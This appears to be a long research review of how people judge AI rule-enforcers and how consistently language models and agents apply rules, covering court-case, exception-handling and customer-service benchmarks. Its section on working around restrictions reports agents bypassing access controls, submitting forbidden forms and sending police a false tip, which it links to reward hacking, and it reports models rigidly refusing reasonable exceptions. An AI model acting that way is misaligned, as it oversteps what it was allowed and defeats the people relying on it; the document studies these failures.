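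In Study 3 the company was a bank, and the rating combined people's willingness to bank there with how appropriate they found the agent's conduct. The AI's advantage was nearly three times as large as in Study 1. Participants also rated whether the agent had ulterior motives, and gave the AI 3.02 out of 7 and the executive 4.36. In a statistical analysis, this difference accounted for part of the AI's advantage, which fits the researchers' theory that people prefer an AI enforcer because it has nothing to gain. But the analysis rests on a correlation, and participants rated the bank before the agent's motives, so some may have thought better of the agent because they already liked the bank.

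### The prediction that failed

Study 4 was designed to test directly whether people favour an AI because they think it has no ulterior motives. Half of the participants learned that the agent, whether AI or human, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. If the explanation is right, the AI's advantage should disappear in this group.

The bad record lowered purchase intentions by more than a point for both agents, but the advantage barely shrank, from 0.32 to 0.30. Nyilasy and colleagues say they did not expect this. They suggest that people believe too strongly in human self-interest for the story to change their minds, and they found that people attributed stronger ulterior motives to the executive than to the AI even when both had the same record.

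This explanation is possible, but the experiment gives it little support. The bad record narrowed the gap in perceived motives by about a third, from 0.75 points to 0.50. If that gap produced all of the AI's advantage, the gap in purchase intentions should also have shrunk by about a third, or a tenth of a point. The sample of 601 participants was far too small to detect such a small change, so the result is compatible with both the researchers' theory and the view that motives don't contribute to the AI's advantage.

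In Study 4, participants rated the AI with a bad record 4.84 out of 7 for ulterior motives, and the executive with no known record only 3.64. So people do think a machine can have ulterior motives. They give it the benefit of the doubt until they hear something against it, and one sentence about past misconduct was enough to make them suspect it more than an ordinary executive.

### Upholding rules and making them

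The last experiment compared upholding rules with making them. The researchers registered their plan in advance and recruited 302 Americans, who read about a clothing company that wanted to pay people fairly and avoid forced labour, although it could save money by being lax. In one version, the company had already committed to outside standards that spelled out what was acceptable, and it needed somebody to apply them. In the other, it had no standards yet and needed somebody to decide what they should be. Participants used a slider to show whether they thought an AI called Evalu8 or a human called Everett would bring about more ethical outcomes, from 0 (strongest preference for the human) to 100 (strongest preference for the AI).

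The average was 46.9 when the job was to uphold rules and 34.5 when it was to make them (*d* = 0.34). When explaining their answers, 35% of participants who read about upholding rules mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those who read about making them. The idea that moral questions need a human appeared in 33% of explanations about upholding rules and 52% of those about making them.

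This is good evidence that people distinguish the two jobs, but not that they prefer an AI for either. The average of 46.9 is slightly on the human side of the midpoint and statistically indistinguishable from no preference. Participants also disagreed sharply. Their answers had a standard deviation of 38 points, whereas answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have one of about 29, so many participants must have pushed the slider close to one end or the other. An organisation that announced an AI enforcer on the strength of this study should expect about as many people to dislike the decision as to like it.

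Any of three differences could explain why the AI did better in the earlier studies. Participants in those studies saw only one agent each, so they never compared the two directly. They rated a company rather than the outcomes of the work. And the human was an executive in a firm that, in most of the stories, paid its executives according to its profits, whereas Study 5 described the temptation as the company's. Study 5 changed all three at once, so its results cannot separate their effects.

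The executive's pay matters most for interpreting the theory. Nyilasy and colleagues deliberately put a conflict of interest into every scenario, since companies adopt compliance rules to guard against self-interest. Many workplaces do have such conflicts, but this design meant that Studies 1 to 4 compared an AI with a person who had a reason to cheat, so it is unsurprising that participants suspected the person. None of the five experiments included a human with clearly nothing to gain, such as an outside auditor on a fixed fee. If such an auditor did as well as Evalu8, the advantage would belong to disinterested enforcers in general, and a company could get it without buying software.

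The stories also left out the people behind the AI, who might have had bonuses at stake too. The researchers acknowledge that customers could change their minds if they thought an employee was controlling the system for dishonest purposes, and leave this question to future work.

Finally, being willing to buy shoes is very different from relying on AI. The participants imagined themselves as customers, not as executives deciding whether to act on a flag or factory managers whose sites might fail an inspection, and they had nothing to lose if the AI enforcer did its job badly.

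### A car that keeps to the speed limit

In a Japanese study, by contrast, the person judging the rule-follower was also the one inconvenienced. For *Public expectations of the judgment of artificial intelligence*, Tanibe asked 221 people who drove at least once a week to imagine a road with a limit of 50 km/h on which most cars were doing 60 to 65. The car ahead of them was doing exactly 50, and heavy traffic made it hard to change lanes. Some participants read that this car was fully self-driving. The others read nothing about who was driving and presumably assumed it was a person.

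Tanibe expected people to be more accepting of the self-driving car, on the theory that they want AI to follow written rules to the letter. Participants rated the car on positive statements, such as that it was driving appropriately and could be trusted, and on negative ones, such as that it was a nuisance and inflexible. They also rated how far drivers, or the designers of self-driving cars, should put the flow of traffic ahead of the speed limit. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the three measures.

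One difference appeared in a further analysis, which Tanibe describes as exploratory. Drivers who usually keep to the limit rated both cars about equally on the positive statements, at 4.9 out of 7. Drivers who usually go with the traffic gave the self-driving car 3.95 and the other car 3.47. They seem to mind strictness less in a machine than in a fellow driver. But this pattern only just reached significance (*p* = .046) and appeared on one measure out of three. On the negative statements, the same drivers were as annoyed by the self-driving car as by the other one. A result like this can easily arise by chance when several measures are tested.

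The main result doesn't refute Nyilasy and colleagues, because a study with 221 participants would miss an effect as small as the one in their Study 1 about half the time. Tanibe also mentions that participants may have held the self-driving car's passenger responsible, since a passenger might be able to set the car to favour speed or legality. Opinions about breaking the limit were lukewarm on average, so the conflict between written and unwritten rules may have been weaker than the study needed.

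The two studies may also differ because a driver who keeps to the speed limit has no obvious ulterior motive. If people favour AI enforcers because they suspect humans of self-interest, they should show little or no preference when a story involves no self-interest, which is what Tanibe found.

*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, a researchers' account from Springer Nature Communities, describes two experiments that support the same conclusion. In the first, participants read about an employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague. Most were reluctant to call the refusal either good or bad. They then read a verdict from a human or AI manager, and accepted it about equally readily in both cases. In the second experiment, participants saw two managers disagree. They preferred the AI's verdict only when the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it. When the verdicts were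 reversed, they had no clear preference. The managers in these stories had no money at stake and no settled rule to apply, whereas both factors supported a general preference for AI in the shoe company.

### Aversion to machines that decide about people

Older research had led psychologists to expect people to reject AI in moral matters altogether. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray asked whether it was acceptable for a machine to make decisions that seriously affect others. According to Tanibe's summary, these included whether to parole a prisoner or choose a risky medical treatment, and whether an autonomous weapon should attack. In each case, participants found it less acceptable for an AI to decide than for a human, and this aversion was linked to a belief that AI has no mind.

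No rule settles these decisions. A parole board has to predict what a prisoner will do and weigh his freedom against the safety of others. Bigman and Gray's results are therefore closer to the rule-making half of Study 5, where participants leaned clearly towards the human, than to checking a factory against a list of banned practices. The belief that machines have no mind could explain both reactions. It would count against a machine on a parole board, because the machine could not feel for a prisoner, and in its favour as an inspector, because it could not want a bonus.

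People don't always expect machines to follow rules more strictly than humans do. Tanibe describes an experiment by Malle and colleagues (2015) about a runaway trolley that will kill four people unless somebody diverts it towards one. Participants thought it worse for a human to divert the trolley than to leave it alone, but worse for a robot to do nothing. They wanted the robot to save more lives, even though that meant breaking the ordinary rule against causing a death. When a rule and its consequences conflict this starkly, people seem to drop the common view of machines as strict rule-followers and expect them to calculate the best outcome instead.

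In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), Newman, Fast and Harmon studied how people react when an algorithm rather than a manager evaluates employees. In laboratory experiments and a large experiment inside an organisation, people thought the algorithm's decisions were less fair, even when they were identical to a manager's. The researchers argue that this is because an algorithm seems to reduce a person to numbers. Employees suspect that it ignored whatever cannot be counted, such as the help they gave a colleague or the reason for a bad month, and so decided on poorer information.

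This objection concerns accuracy, not favouritism. An employee can accept that the algorithm treats everybody alike and still think it unfair because it judges everybody only by figures. The man who told Pew that he was a series of keywords made the same complaint. This also explains how Pew's respondents could expect AI to be more even-handed than a recruiter and still decline to apply for the job.

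### Where people accept an AI enforcer

Many of these findings fit a pattern in which AI does best when the rule is already settled, the human alternative could gain by bending it, and someone other than the participant is being judged. The first four experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues met all three conditions. In Tanibe's scenario, the human had no motive to bend the rule, and Bigman and Gray's decisions had no settled rule to follow. Pew asked respondents to imagine being the applicants themselves.

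The pattern is still a conjecture, because the studies took place in different countries over about a decade and measured different things, and no researcher has varied all three conditions in one experiment. In a simple direct test, participants could all read about the same expenses rule and the same AI checker, with only some told that it checks their own claims and the rest told that it checks the chief executive's.

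Other research gives some support to the part about motives. Castelo (2024), cited by Nyilasy and colleagues, found that people who live with more corruption are more willing to let algorithms allocate resources, because they expect algorithms to reduce it. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Corruption could be one reason, but people in emerging economies also used AI more and were more likely to have had training in it, which might explain the difference just as well.

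There is also evidence that a personal stake biases people's judgements of humans more than their judgements of AI. The abstract of *When AI is Fairer Than Humans* (2025) describes three experiments in which 1,880 Americans judged financial decisions. Participants thought an unfair decision-maker was fairer and more moral when they benefited from the decision. This bias was weaker when the decision-maker was an AI, partly because participants liked the AI less and saw it as having less of a mind. The experiments concerned dividing money rather than enforcing rules, so it is a guess that an offender would feel more goodwill towards an inspector who overlooks a violation than towards software that does the same.

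### What people say and what they do

None of these studies observed anybody relying on an AI. Participants in the experiments gave opinions about imaginary companies, cars and managers, and lost nothing if they were wrong. Stated trust can also be a poor guide to behaviour, as Everett and colleagues' example of AI moral advisers showed. Experiments with real payoffs come closer to the choices people make when they have something to lose.

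Some respondents may also have given the answers they thought sounded best. Tanibe suspects that participants were reluctant to approve of speeding, even in an anonymous questionnaire. Gillespie and colleagues think their respondents may, for the same reason, have underreported careless use of AI at work. If so, people are less strict about rules and less careful with AI than they claim.

Self-reports are especially unsuited to measuring overreliance. To judge whether an employee should have checked an output, a researcher needs to see the output, the correct answer and the evidence the employee had at the time, but a questionnaire records only what the employee remembers. The 56% who said that AI had led them into mistakes include only people who noticed their mistakes. An employee who accepted a wrong reading of a rule and never discovered the error would sincerely report that no mistake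 had occurred.

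## Tests of how consistently AI systems apply rules

Researchers can test the public's expectation by giving AI systems cases to decide and comparing the answers. When given a clear rule and a case to judge, language models tend to apply the rule evenly, and more strictly than most people would. They are much less dependable when they must follow a rule while doing another task.

### Measuring consistency

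A company might use a language model to check expense claims against a limit of $50 per meal. A tester can submit the same claim many times and count how often the verdict changes. She can also reword the claim, for instance from a form into an email, or change a detail irrelevant to the rule, such as the employee's name. The verdict should stay the same each time. But a tool that rejected everything would pass all these tests, so she should also raise the price of a meal from $45 to $55 and check that the verdict changes.

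Small variations between runs matter more than they seem to. Suppose the model gives its usual verdict on a claim 95% of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise. If two employees submit identical claims, they get different answers when the first receives the usual verdict and the second the unusual one, or the other way round. The probability is

2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095,

so about 9.5% of such pairs get different answers, nearly twice the 5% that a reader might expect. In general, if the model gives its usual verdict with probability *p*, the share of unequal pairs is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

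This calculation assumes that the model is equally inconsistent on every claim. An average of 95% could also come from a model that always gives the same answer on 90% of claims and is equally likely to give either answer on the other 10%. Only 5% of all pairs would then get different answers, but half of the pairs among the borderline claims would. The average is therefore a poor guide to how the model treats employees whose claims are hardest to decide.

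The company could run each claim three times and take the majority verdict. If the runs are independent, this raises the usual verdict's share from 95% to 99.3% and cuts the share of unequal pairs to about 1.4%. The company could also lower the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are. At zero, repeated runs are nearly identical, though a reworded claim may still get a different verdict. Neither method helps if the usual verdict is wrong.

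### A language model on the bench

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes trial. The earlier experimenters had written four versions of the case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

Spamann and Klöhn (2016) reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* that the precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, while the rates at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would influence the judges more than the defendant's characteristics. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention those characteristics.

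Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, the reverse of the pattern among the judges. Posner and Saran tried changing the prompt but could not make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They call it a *formalist*, meaning one who decides by the stated rule alone, without weighing sympathy or consequences.

The defendant's characteristics were legally irrelevant, so GPT-4o passed a test of consistency that the judges failed. Posner and Saran still think the judges may have done the better job. They argue, in a passage quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Norton, that the ability to depart from a rule is a strength when the rule would produce a bad outcome. They also point to the law students in the same experiment. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) found in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* that 91 students at elite schools followed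 the law and ignored sympathy, as GPT-4o later did. Posner and Saran reason that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than they are.

This argument is weak. Students could be worse at judging overall and still be better at disregarding a defendant's charm. The judges also did not openly set the law aside for a moral reason. Their opinions never mentioned what seems to have influenced them, and a losing party cannot appeal against a consideration that the judgment leaves out.

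In a second experiment, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case about a car accident in which the court had to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges had done so 52% of the time. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner later said in a public lecture on the results that the judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes made errors of fact or law.

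The judges' score is surprisingly low. The original experiment varied whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska and in which of the two states the parties lived, so a judge who tossed a coin between the two states' laws would have been right about half the time. Klerman and Spamann (2022) reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* that the judges had realistic materials and 50 minutes to decide, and found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions.

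Klerman and Spamann had also varied whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, to compare a precise rule with a standard. Wyoming courts traditionally apply the law of the place where an accident happened, while South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5 made no errors under either. The standard is open to interpretation, however, and errors under it were judged against the experimenters' own reading.

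In the accident case, Klerman and Spamann made either the injured person or the defendant more sympathetic, and found no effect on the judges. The evidence that sympathy sways judges but not the AI system therefore comes from the war crimes case alone, where only about 15 judges saw each defendant.

### One model or several

Running GPT-5 sixty-one times is closer to asking one judge the same question sixty-one times than to asking sixty-one judges with different training and opinions. A perfect score shows that GPT-5 is consistent with itself, but if courts bought different models, they could still treat like cases differently.

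Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal came along and the other party could be fully compensated. In the baseline version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. At these rates, two people who both asked GPT-5 would always get the same advice, and two who both asked Claude would get different advice at most 7.5% of the time. If one asked GPT-5 and the other asked Claude, they would get different advice 96% of the time.

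No precise rule settles whether somebody should break a contract and pay damages, so neither model was wrong. They disagreed on a question of values, as Coan and Surden's argument about hidden judgement would predict. Two good models should agree much more often on a question with a clear legal answer. A company changing AI suppliers could first run a few hundred old cases through both models and read the ones on which they differ.

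### Details that should make no difference

Language models may still respond to personal characteristics in other cases, even though a defendant's likeability didn't affect GPT-4o's decisions. *Do you feel 'judged' by AI?* (Steigman, 2026) describes a study in which Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover of the Hebrew University compared more than 43,000 simulated decisions by language models with those of about a thousand people. The decisions included how much to lend a small business owner and whether to trust a babysitter.

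Like the human participants, the models favoured people who seemed competent, honest and kind. The models appeared to score each quality separately, while people formed one overall impression. Lerman calls the models' judgements more systematic than people's. In decisions about money, the models' answers also changed with a person's age and religion, and in some cases gender, even when every other detail was the same. Older people often did better, but sometimes worse. Dover says the models' biases could be more systematic than human biases, and sometimes stronger.

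A model can give the same answer every time and still be swayed by irrelevant details. This may have happened with the loans and not in the war crimes case because the appeal came with a precedent to follow, while the models were not told how to set the size of a loan, which left more room for personal details to affect the answer. If so, a bank that tells a model to lend up to three times monthly profit should see less of this bias than one that asks for a sensible amount, but the study as described did not compare the two.

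Jain, Calacci and Wilson found an early example of the same problem in a 2024 study. They gave models descriptions of home surveillance videos and asked whether to call the police. According to the summary in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026), the models were more likely to call the police in minority neighbourhoods. Those models are now several generations old, so the finding is weak evidence of how often current ones would do this. The study is still a good example of how to test for the problem, because a security firm might really give a model a standard like "call the police if something looks suspicious".

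A tester can check whether a word in a loan application biases an AI system by changing that word and submitting the application a thousand times. Repeating the test this often with a loan officer would be impractical. The method can only find biases linked to details that the tester thinks to vary.

### When people would make an exception

DiSorbo and colleagues tested how people and AI models handle rules that fit a case badly. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and a request to depart from it, and varied the size of the departure across six levels. They gave the scenarios to 303 Americans and 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and recorded how often each refused the request.

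In one scenario, a shop accepts returns only if the shirt is in its original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Of the human participants, 72.7% would process the return, and many said the damage was not the customer's fault. The models usually refused because the shirt was not in its original condition.

In another scenario, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. The models almost always would not buy it, while 92.3% of people would. In a third scenario, families with a monthly income of $150 or less receive food stamps the same day, and others may wait up to 45 days. If a family's income were $151, 79.1% of people would give them the food stamps immediately.

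People's answers depended on how far a request went beyond the rule. When a pizza chain delivered only within 10 miles, 90.6% of people refused a customer 25 miles away, but 59.6% would deliver to one 10.01 miles away. The models mostly refused both. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

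These results show that the models were strict, but not that strictness was always wrong. The case for an exception is strongest for the shirt, because the shop presumably wrote its policy to stop customers from returning things they had damaged themselves. It is also good for the flour, since the friend would surely rather have a cake than save a cent. The food stamps case is harder because an income limit has to fall somewhere, and if $151 is close enough, a family on $152 can fairly ask why they must wait. A real official might also break the law by helping the first family, whereas the participants, who were paid $2.73 for a short online study, faced no consequences either way. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may stick closer to policy than laypeople, and that strictness may be preferable where exceptions carry serious legal consequences.

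Asking the models to reason ethically barely helped. When told to judge by consequences, GPT-4o still refused to buy the flour, on the grounds that going one cent over budget might upset the friend. Asking GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, to reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

*Fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on example answers, worked much better. DiSorbo and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the participants' yes-or-no answers, either alone or with the person's explanation. Examples with explanations averaged about 18 words. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

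| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes or no only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o did much better with explanations than with bare answers, even though it saw only 50 explanations per scenario and 303 bare answers. Gemini saw 303 of each and did slightly better with bare answers. DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide, but only the GPT-4o result supports this. That result is also rough, because OpenAI's platform rejected most of the training sets, leaving four scenarios for one method and five for the other.

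The last row is the most useful for an employer. After a model was trained on exceptions in one setting, its decisions became more like people's in settings it had not seen, so a company might not need examples for every policy. A further analysis showed that the models had not merely learned to refuse less often.

Using people's refusal rates as the target can make a model inconsistent. About 60% of people favoured delivering to the customer at 10.01 miles. A model that matched them perfectly would approve about 60% of identical orders and refuse the rest, so by the formula above, two identical customers would get different answers 48% of the time. The original models, which almost always refused, were far more consistent. DiSorbo and colleagues partly solved this problem by setting the temperature of the fine-tuned models to zero. The models then nearly always gave the same answer at a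 given level of a scenario but remained more lenient overall than the originals. A pizza chain could get both flexibility and consistency this way if it accepted the point at which the model switched from yes to no.

DiSorbo and colleagues tested models as recent as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since replaced. Training easily changed how strictly the models applied rules, so their strictness is best seen as a result of how developers trained these particular models, and buyers can expect it to vary between releases.

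### Keeping to a policy while doing a job

In all these experiments, researchers gave the model a rule and a case and asked for a decision. An AI *agent* carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a booking system, and must follow the company's policy throughout. Many researchers test this with τ²-bench, which simulates customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. For example, the agent might have to change a flight, but only after confirming the customer's identity and checking that the ticket allows changes.

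Because one success might be luck, researchers often report *pass^k*, the share of tasks that an agent gets right on all of *k* attempts. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing a task correctly, its chance of succeeding four times in a row is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 averaged 0.42 on pass^4 across the three companies, meaning that it got 42% of tasks right on all four attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt must lie between 42% and about 80%. The rate would be about 80% if every task were equally hard, and 42% if the agent always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest. The difference matters to a manager because she could find the tasks that the agent always fails and give them to staff, but could not do this if its mistakes were spread unpredictably across all tasks.

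Kang and colleagues tried to stop a model from doing things a policy forbids and from skipping things it requires. They turned each policy into a map of steps and had a second copy of the model check, after each customer reply, which steps were still outstanding. Average pass^4 rose to 0.62. The largest gain, from 0.19 to 0.61, was in telecoms, where the policy consists mostly of step-by-step procedures.

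*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a simpler checker, which reads the conversation and the policy before the agent takes an action such as changing a booking. Earlier checkers examined only the proposed action, so they could detect that the agent was about to change a flight, but not whether the customer had agreed to the fee. On the airline tasks, the new checker raised pass^4 by 6 to 12 percentage points for three leading models, and by 16 for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

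Low scores on these benchmarks may partly reflect ambiguous policies. As its subtitle indicates, *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) is about cases where benchmarks count this ambiguity as an error by the agent. For example, if an airline's policy allows free changes "in case of illness" and a passenger's child is ill, an agent could reasonably grant or refuse the free change, but the benchmark's answer key accepts only one of these. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may also do better.

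Clinical auditing is more of a compliance task than customer service is, because the auditor compares a record with a written standard. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 such audits. One question was whether an intensive care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to determine the patient's normal level of creatinine (a substance that healthy kidneys clear from the blood), then find the time of the scan, check for long-term dialysis, and apply the official criteria to the later blood tests. It could also answer that the record lacked the necessary data or that the case was medically ambiguous.

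GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict in 72.8% of audits and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. The criteria for kidney injury are precise, so this result shows that much of the difficulty of applying a rule can lie in establishing the facts. Posner and Saran gave their models a written statement of the facts, which auditors seldom have.

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 would have needed more supervision than Sonnet 5. Chatrath and colleagues calculated that, to meet a target of 76% reliability, a clinician would have to review 39.2% of audits with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. A hospital needs to be able to tell which verdicts are likely to be wrong, and overall accuracy doesn't measure that.

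### Working around a restriction

Agents sometimes break restrictions outright. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by US government agencies. Models submitted forms they should not have and reached data behind a fee or an access control. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

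According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence. When a model could not finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. A model that only reports the problem, such as a form that won't load, has followed the rules, just as an employee who did the same would have.

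Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. It seems to have misunderstood the website. Following instructions strictly also does not prevent mistakes that the instructions fail to cover. While working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, the same model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been told not to log in or share personal information, but its instructions did not mention submitting forms, so it broke no written rule, even though almost any person would have known not to send the tip.

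The report describes individual incidents but doesn't give the number of times that models met a similar obstacle and stopped, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is. It does show that the company's models will sometimes get past a restriction, whereas earlier versions would not accept the return of a torn shirt.

### Why a model can be both rigid and lax

The most likely explanation is that success means different things in the two kinds of task. When somebody asks whether a shirt qualifies for a return, the model succeeds by applying the rule correctly, even if the answer is no. An agent asked to fill in a form or run a calculation succeeds by finishing it. The restriction is then one line among many in the agent's instructions, and obeying it may mean failing the task.

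Training can strengthen both habits. Posner argues that language models learn law from its "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions, which presents decisions as following from rules. Agents also learn by trial and error, with a reward for completing tasks. If the reward depends only on the result, a model that gets round an obstacle gets a higher reward than one that stops and reports it. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, satisfying the measure of success in a way that defeats its purpose. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), an account from the Russian technology press, links the October cases to reward hacking and reports that Anthropic is reviewing its training environments so that they do not reward workarounds. It also repeats Anthropic's warning that a model's explanation of its action is not reliable evidence of why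 it acted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes some earlier and more serious incidents to motivated reasoning, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and the company's own security failures.

A model may also lose track of a rule. If an agent followed a restriction at 99% of steps and the steps were independent, it would complete a 50-step task without a breach only about 61% of the time, compared with 99% for a single question.

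In the customer service experiments in *PolicyGuide* and *PolicyGuard*, the checker was the same model as the agent it was checking. When its job was to compare the conversation with the policy, GPT-5.4 could spot lapses it had made while serving the customer. This suggests that misreading the policy was not the main cause of the agent's failures. The checkers also used extra computing time and, in some versions, a checklist or a map of the steps, so the change of role may not fully explain the improvement.

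A cleaner test would use one model and one restriction. The researcher would first describe an action and ask the model whether the restriction forbids it, then give the model a task that it could finish only by taking that action. If the model answered correctly but took the action anyway, it would have understood the rule and failed to keep it. An organisation whose model judges other people's expense claims well has only weak evidence that the model will respect spending limits when it books travel itself.

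### How developers choose between rules and judgement

Developers choose between rules and standards when they decide how a model should behave, and a fixed rule is harder for a user to argue away. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules. It makes exceptions for a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic accepts that these rigid rules will occasionally produce bad results, because a single wrong exception would be so harmful. OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by authority. Businesses and users cannot override the rules at the top, but they can change the defaults further down. The Model Spec also tells models to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter.

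A $50 limit on meals is an instruction from the company, not an absolute prohibition, so the model has to infer how strictly the company meant it. The people who bought flour at $10.01 made the same inference about their friend's limit, but they could draw on their experience of friends. A company can remove this uncertainty by stating what should happen near the limit. For example, the model could reject claims above $55 and refer anything between $50 and $55 to a manager. The model then applies a precise rule, and the company can ask the manager to explain any exception.

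## Experiments with money at stake: obeying, choosing and instructing an AI

Economists prefer experiments in which participants' choices affect their earnings, because giving up money to follow a machine's rule is better evidence than saying one would. The sums are small and the tasks are artificial, but these experiments record what people do when an AI sets a rule for them, divides their earnings or acts on their instructions.

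### Obeying a rule that costs money

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people obey a rule that comes from an AI. They showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins, each worth 10 cents. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a stop button, and participants kept the coins that were left. The rule was to wait until a minus sign on the screen changed to a plus before pressing the button. The sign changed after 12 seconds, but participants didn't know that in advance. Pressing at once earned $2, while obeying earned at most 80 cents. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty.

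Half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 64.3% of them obeyed it. The others read that another user of the same survey platform had chosen it, and 63.9% obeyed. Suri and colleagues had predicted that participants would obey more often when a person had chosen the rule. A further test indicated that any true difference was smaller than 6.7 percentage points.

Participants obeyed ChatGPT as often as a person, even though they felt less close to it (3.9 on an 11-point scale, against 5.7 for fellow users). Their attitudes to AI did not predict whether they obeyed it. In Nyilasy and colleagues' last experiment, people leaned towards having a human make the rules. People's opinions about who should write the rules may therefore poorly predict whose rules they will follow.

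Earlier experiments without AI help to explain this. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, gave 14,034 people similar tasks. In the main one, participants moved a circle past a red traffic light and lost money the longer they took, and the rule was to wait for green. Between 55% and 70% followed the rule in the basic versions. Some of this rule-following was probably due to inattention, because 70% waited when the researchers asked no questions about the payoffs beforehand, compared with 58% when they did. The coins task included such questions.

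About 23% of people followed the rule whatever others did or thought, which Gächter and colleagues interpret as intrinsic respect for rules. Roughly another 30% followed it only if enough other people did, or if enough disapproved of breaking it. About 77% of participants waited at the light when they repeated the task alone, but only 55% did when they watched six others jump it.

Participants were also more likely to follow the rule when breaking it caused harm or carried a high risk of punishment. When breaking the rule cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross, 61% waited, compared with 55% when it harmed nobody. Adding a 10% risk of losing all their earnings made almost no difference, while a 90% risk raised the figure to 78%.

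Respect for rules and a wish to fit in don't depend on who made the rule, so they could explain why ChatGPT's rule worked as well as a person's. But participants may also have been obeying the researchers, whose instructions contained the rule in both versions. A participant who believed the researchers wanted her to wait would have waited whether the rule was attributed to ChatGPT or to a person. ChatGPT's part was small. Suri and colleagues had described the task to it in 100 separate chats and asked whether it would impose the rule, and it answered yes 45 times. In a stronger test, the AI itself would give participants the instruction during a conversation.

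Obeying the rule also cost participants less than it appears, about 30 cents on average, because Suri and colleagues paid each of them a bonus for only one of four tasks, picked at random. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that people are no less likely to follow a harmless rule when an AI chose it. A warehouse worker, for example, might follow a pointless instruction from scheduling software as readily as one from a supervisor. Suri and colleagues think the source could matter more if the rule harmed someone or raised an ethical question.

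### Choosing who decides

Following a machine's rule is different from wanting a machine to decide. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) let 212 participants, nearly all students, choose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute their money. Most of them first earned tokens by winning a coin toss, counting zeros in a grid and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. Chugunova and Luhan then paired them and showed both what each had earned before asking them to choose.

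The human decision-maker received a flat fee and an instruction to be fair. The algorithm drew on a survey of 506 people about what a fair division would be. For example, 76% of them would let a player who had earned more by counting keep the difference, so the algorithm did this with a probability of 76%.

Participants chose the algorithm over a human decision-maker about 63% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected most people to choose the algorithm only where they had reason to fear human bias. To create such a reason, they asked everybody at the start which of two paintings they preferred, a trivial choice that can lead people to favour those who share their taste. In one version, participants knew which painting their partner and the human decision-maker had chosen. Participants chose the algorithm 63.9% of the time in this version and 63.3% in the other. Even people who stood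 to gain from a biased human chose the algorithm just as often.

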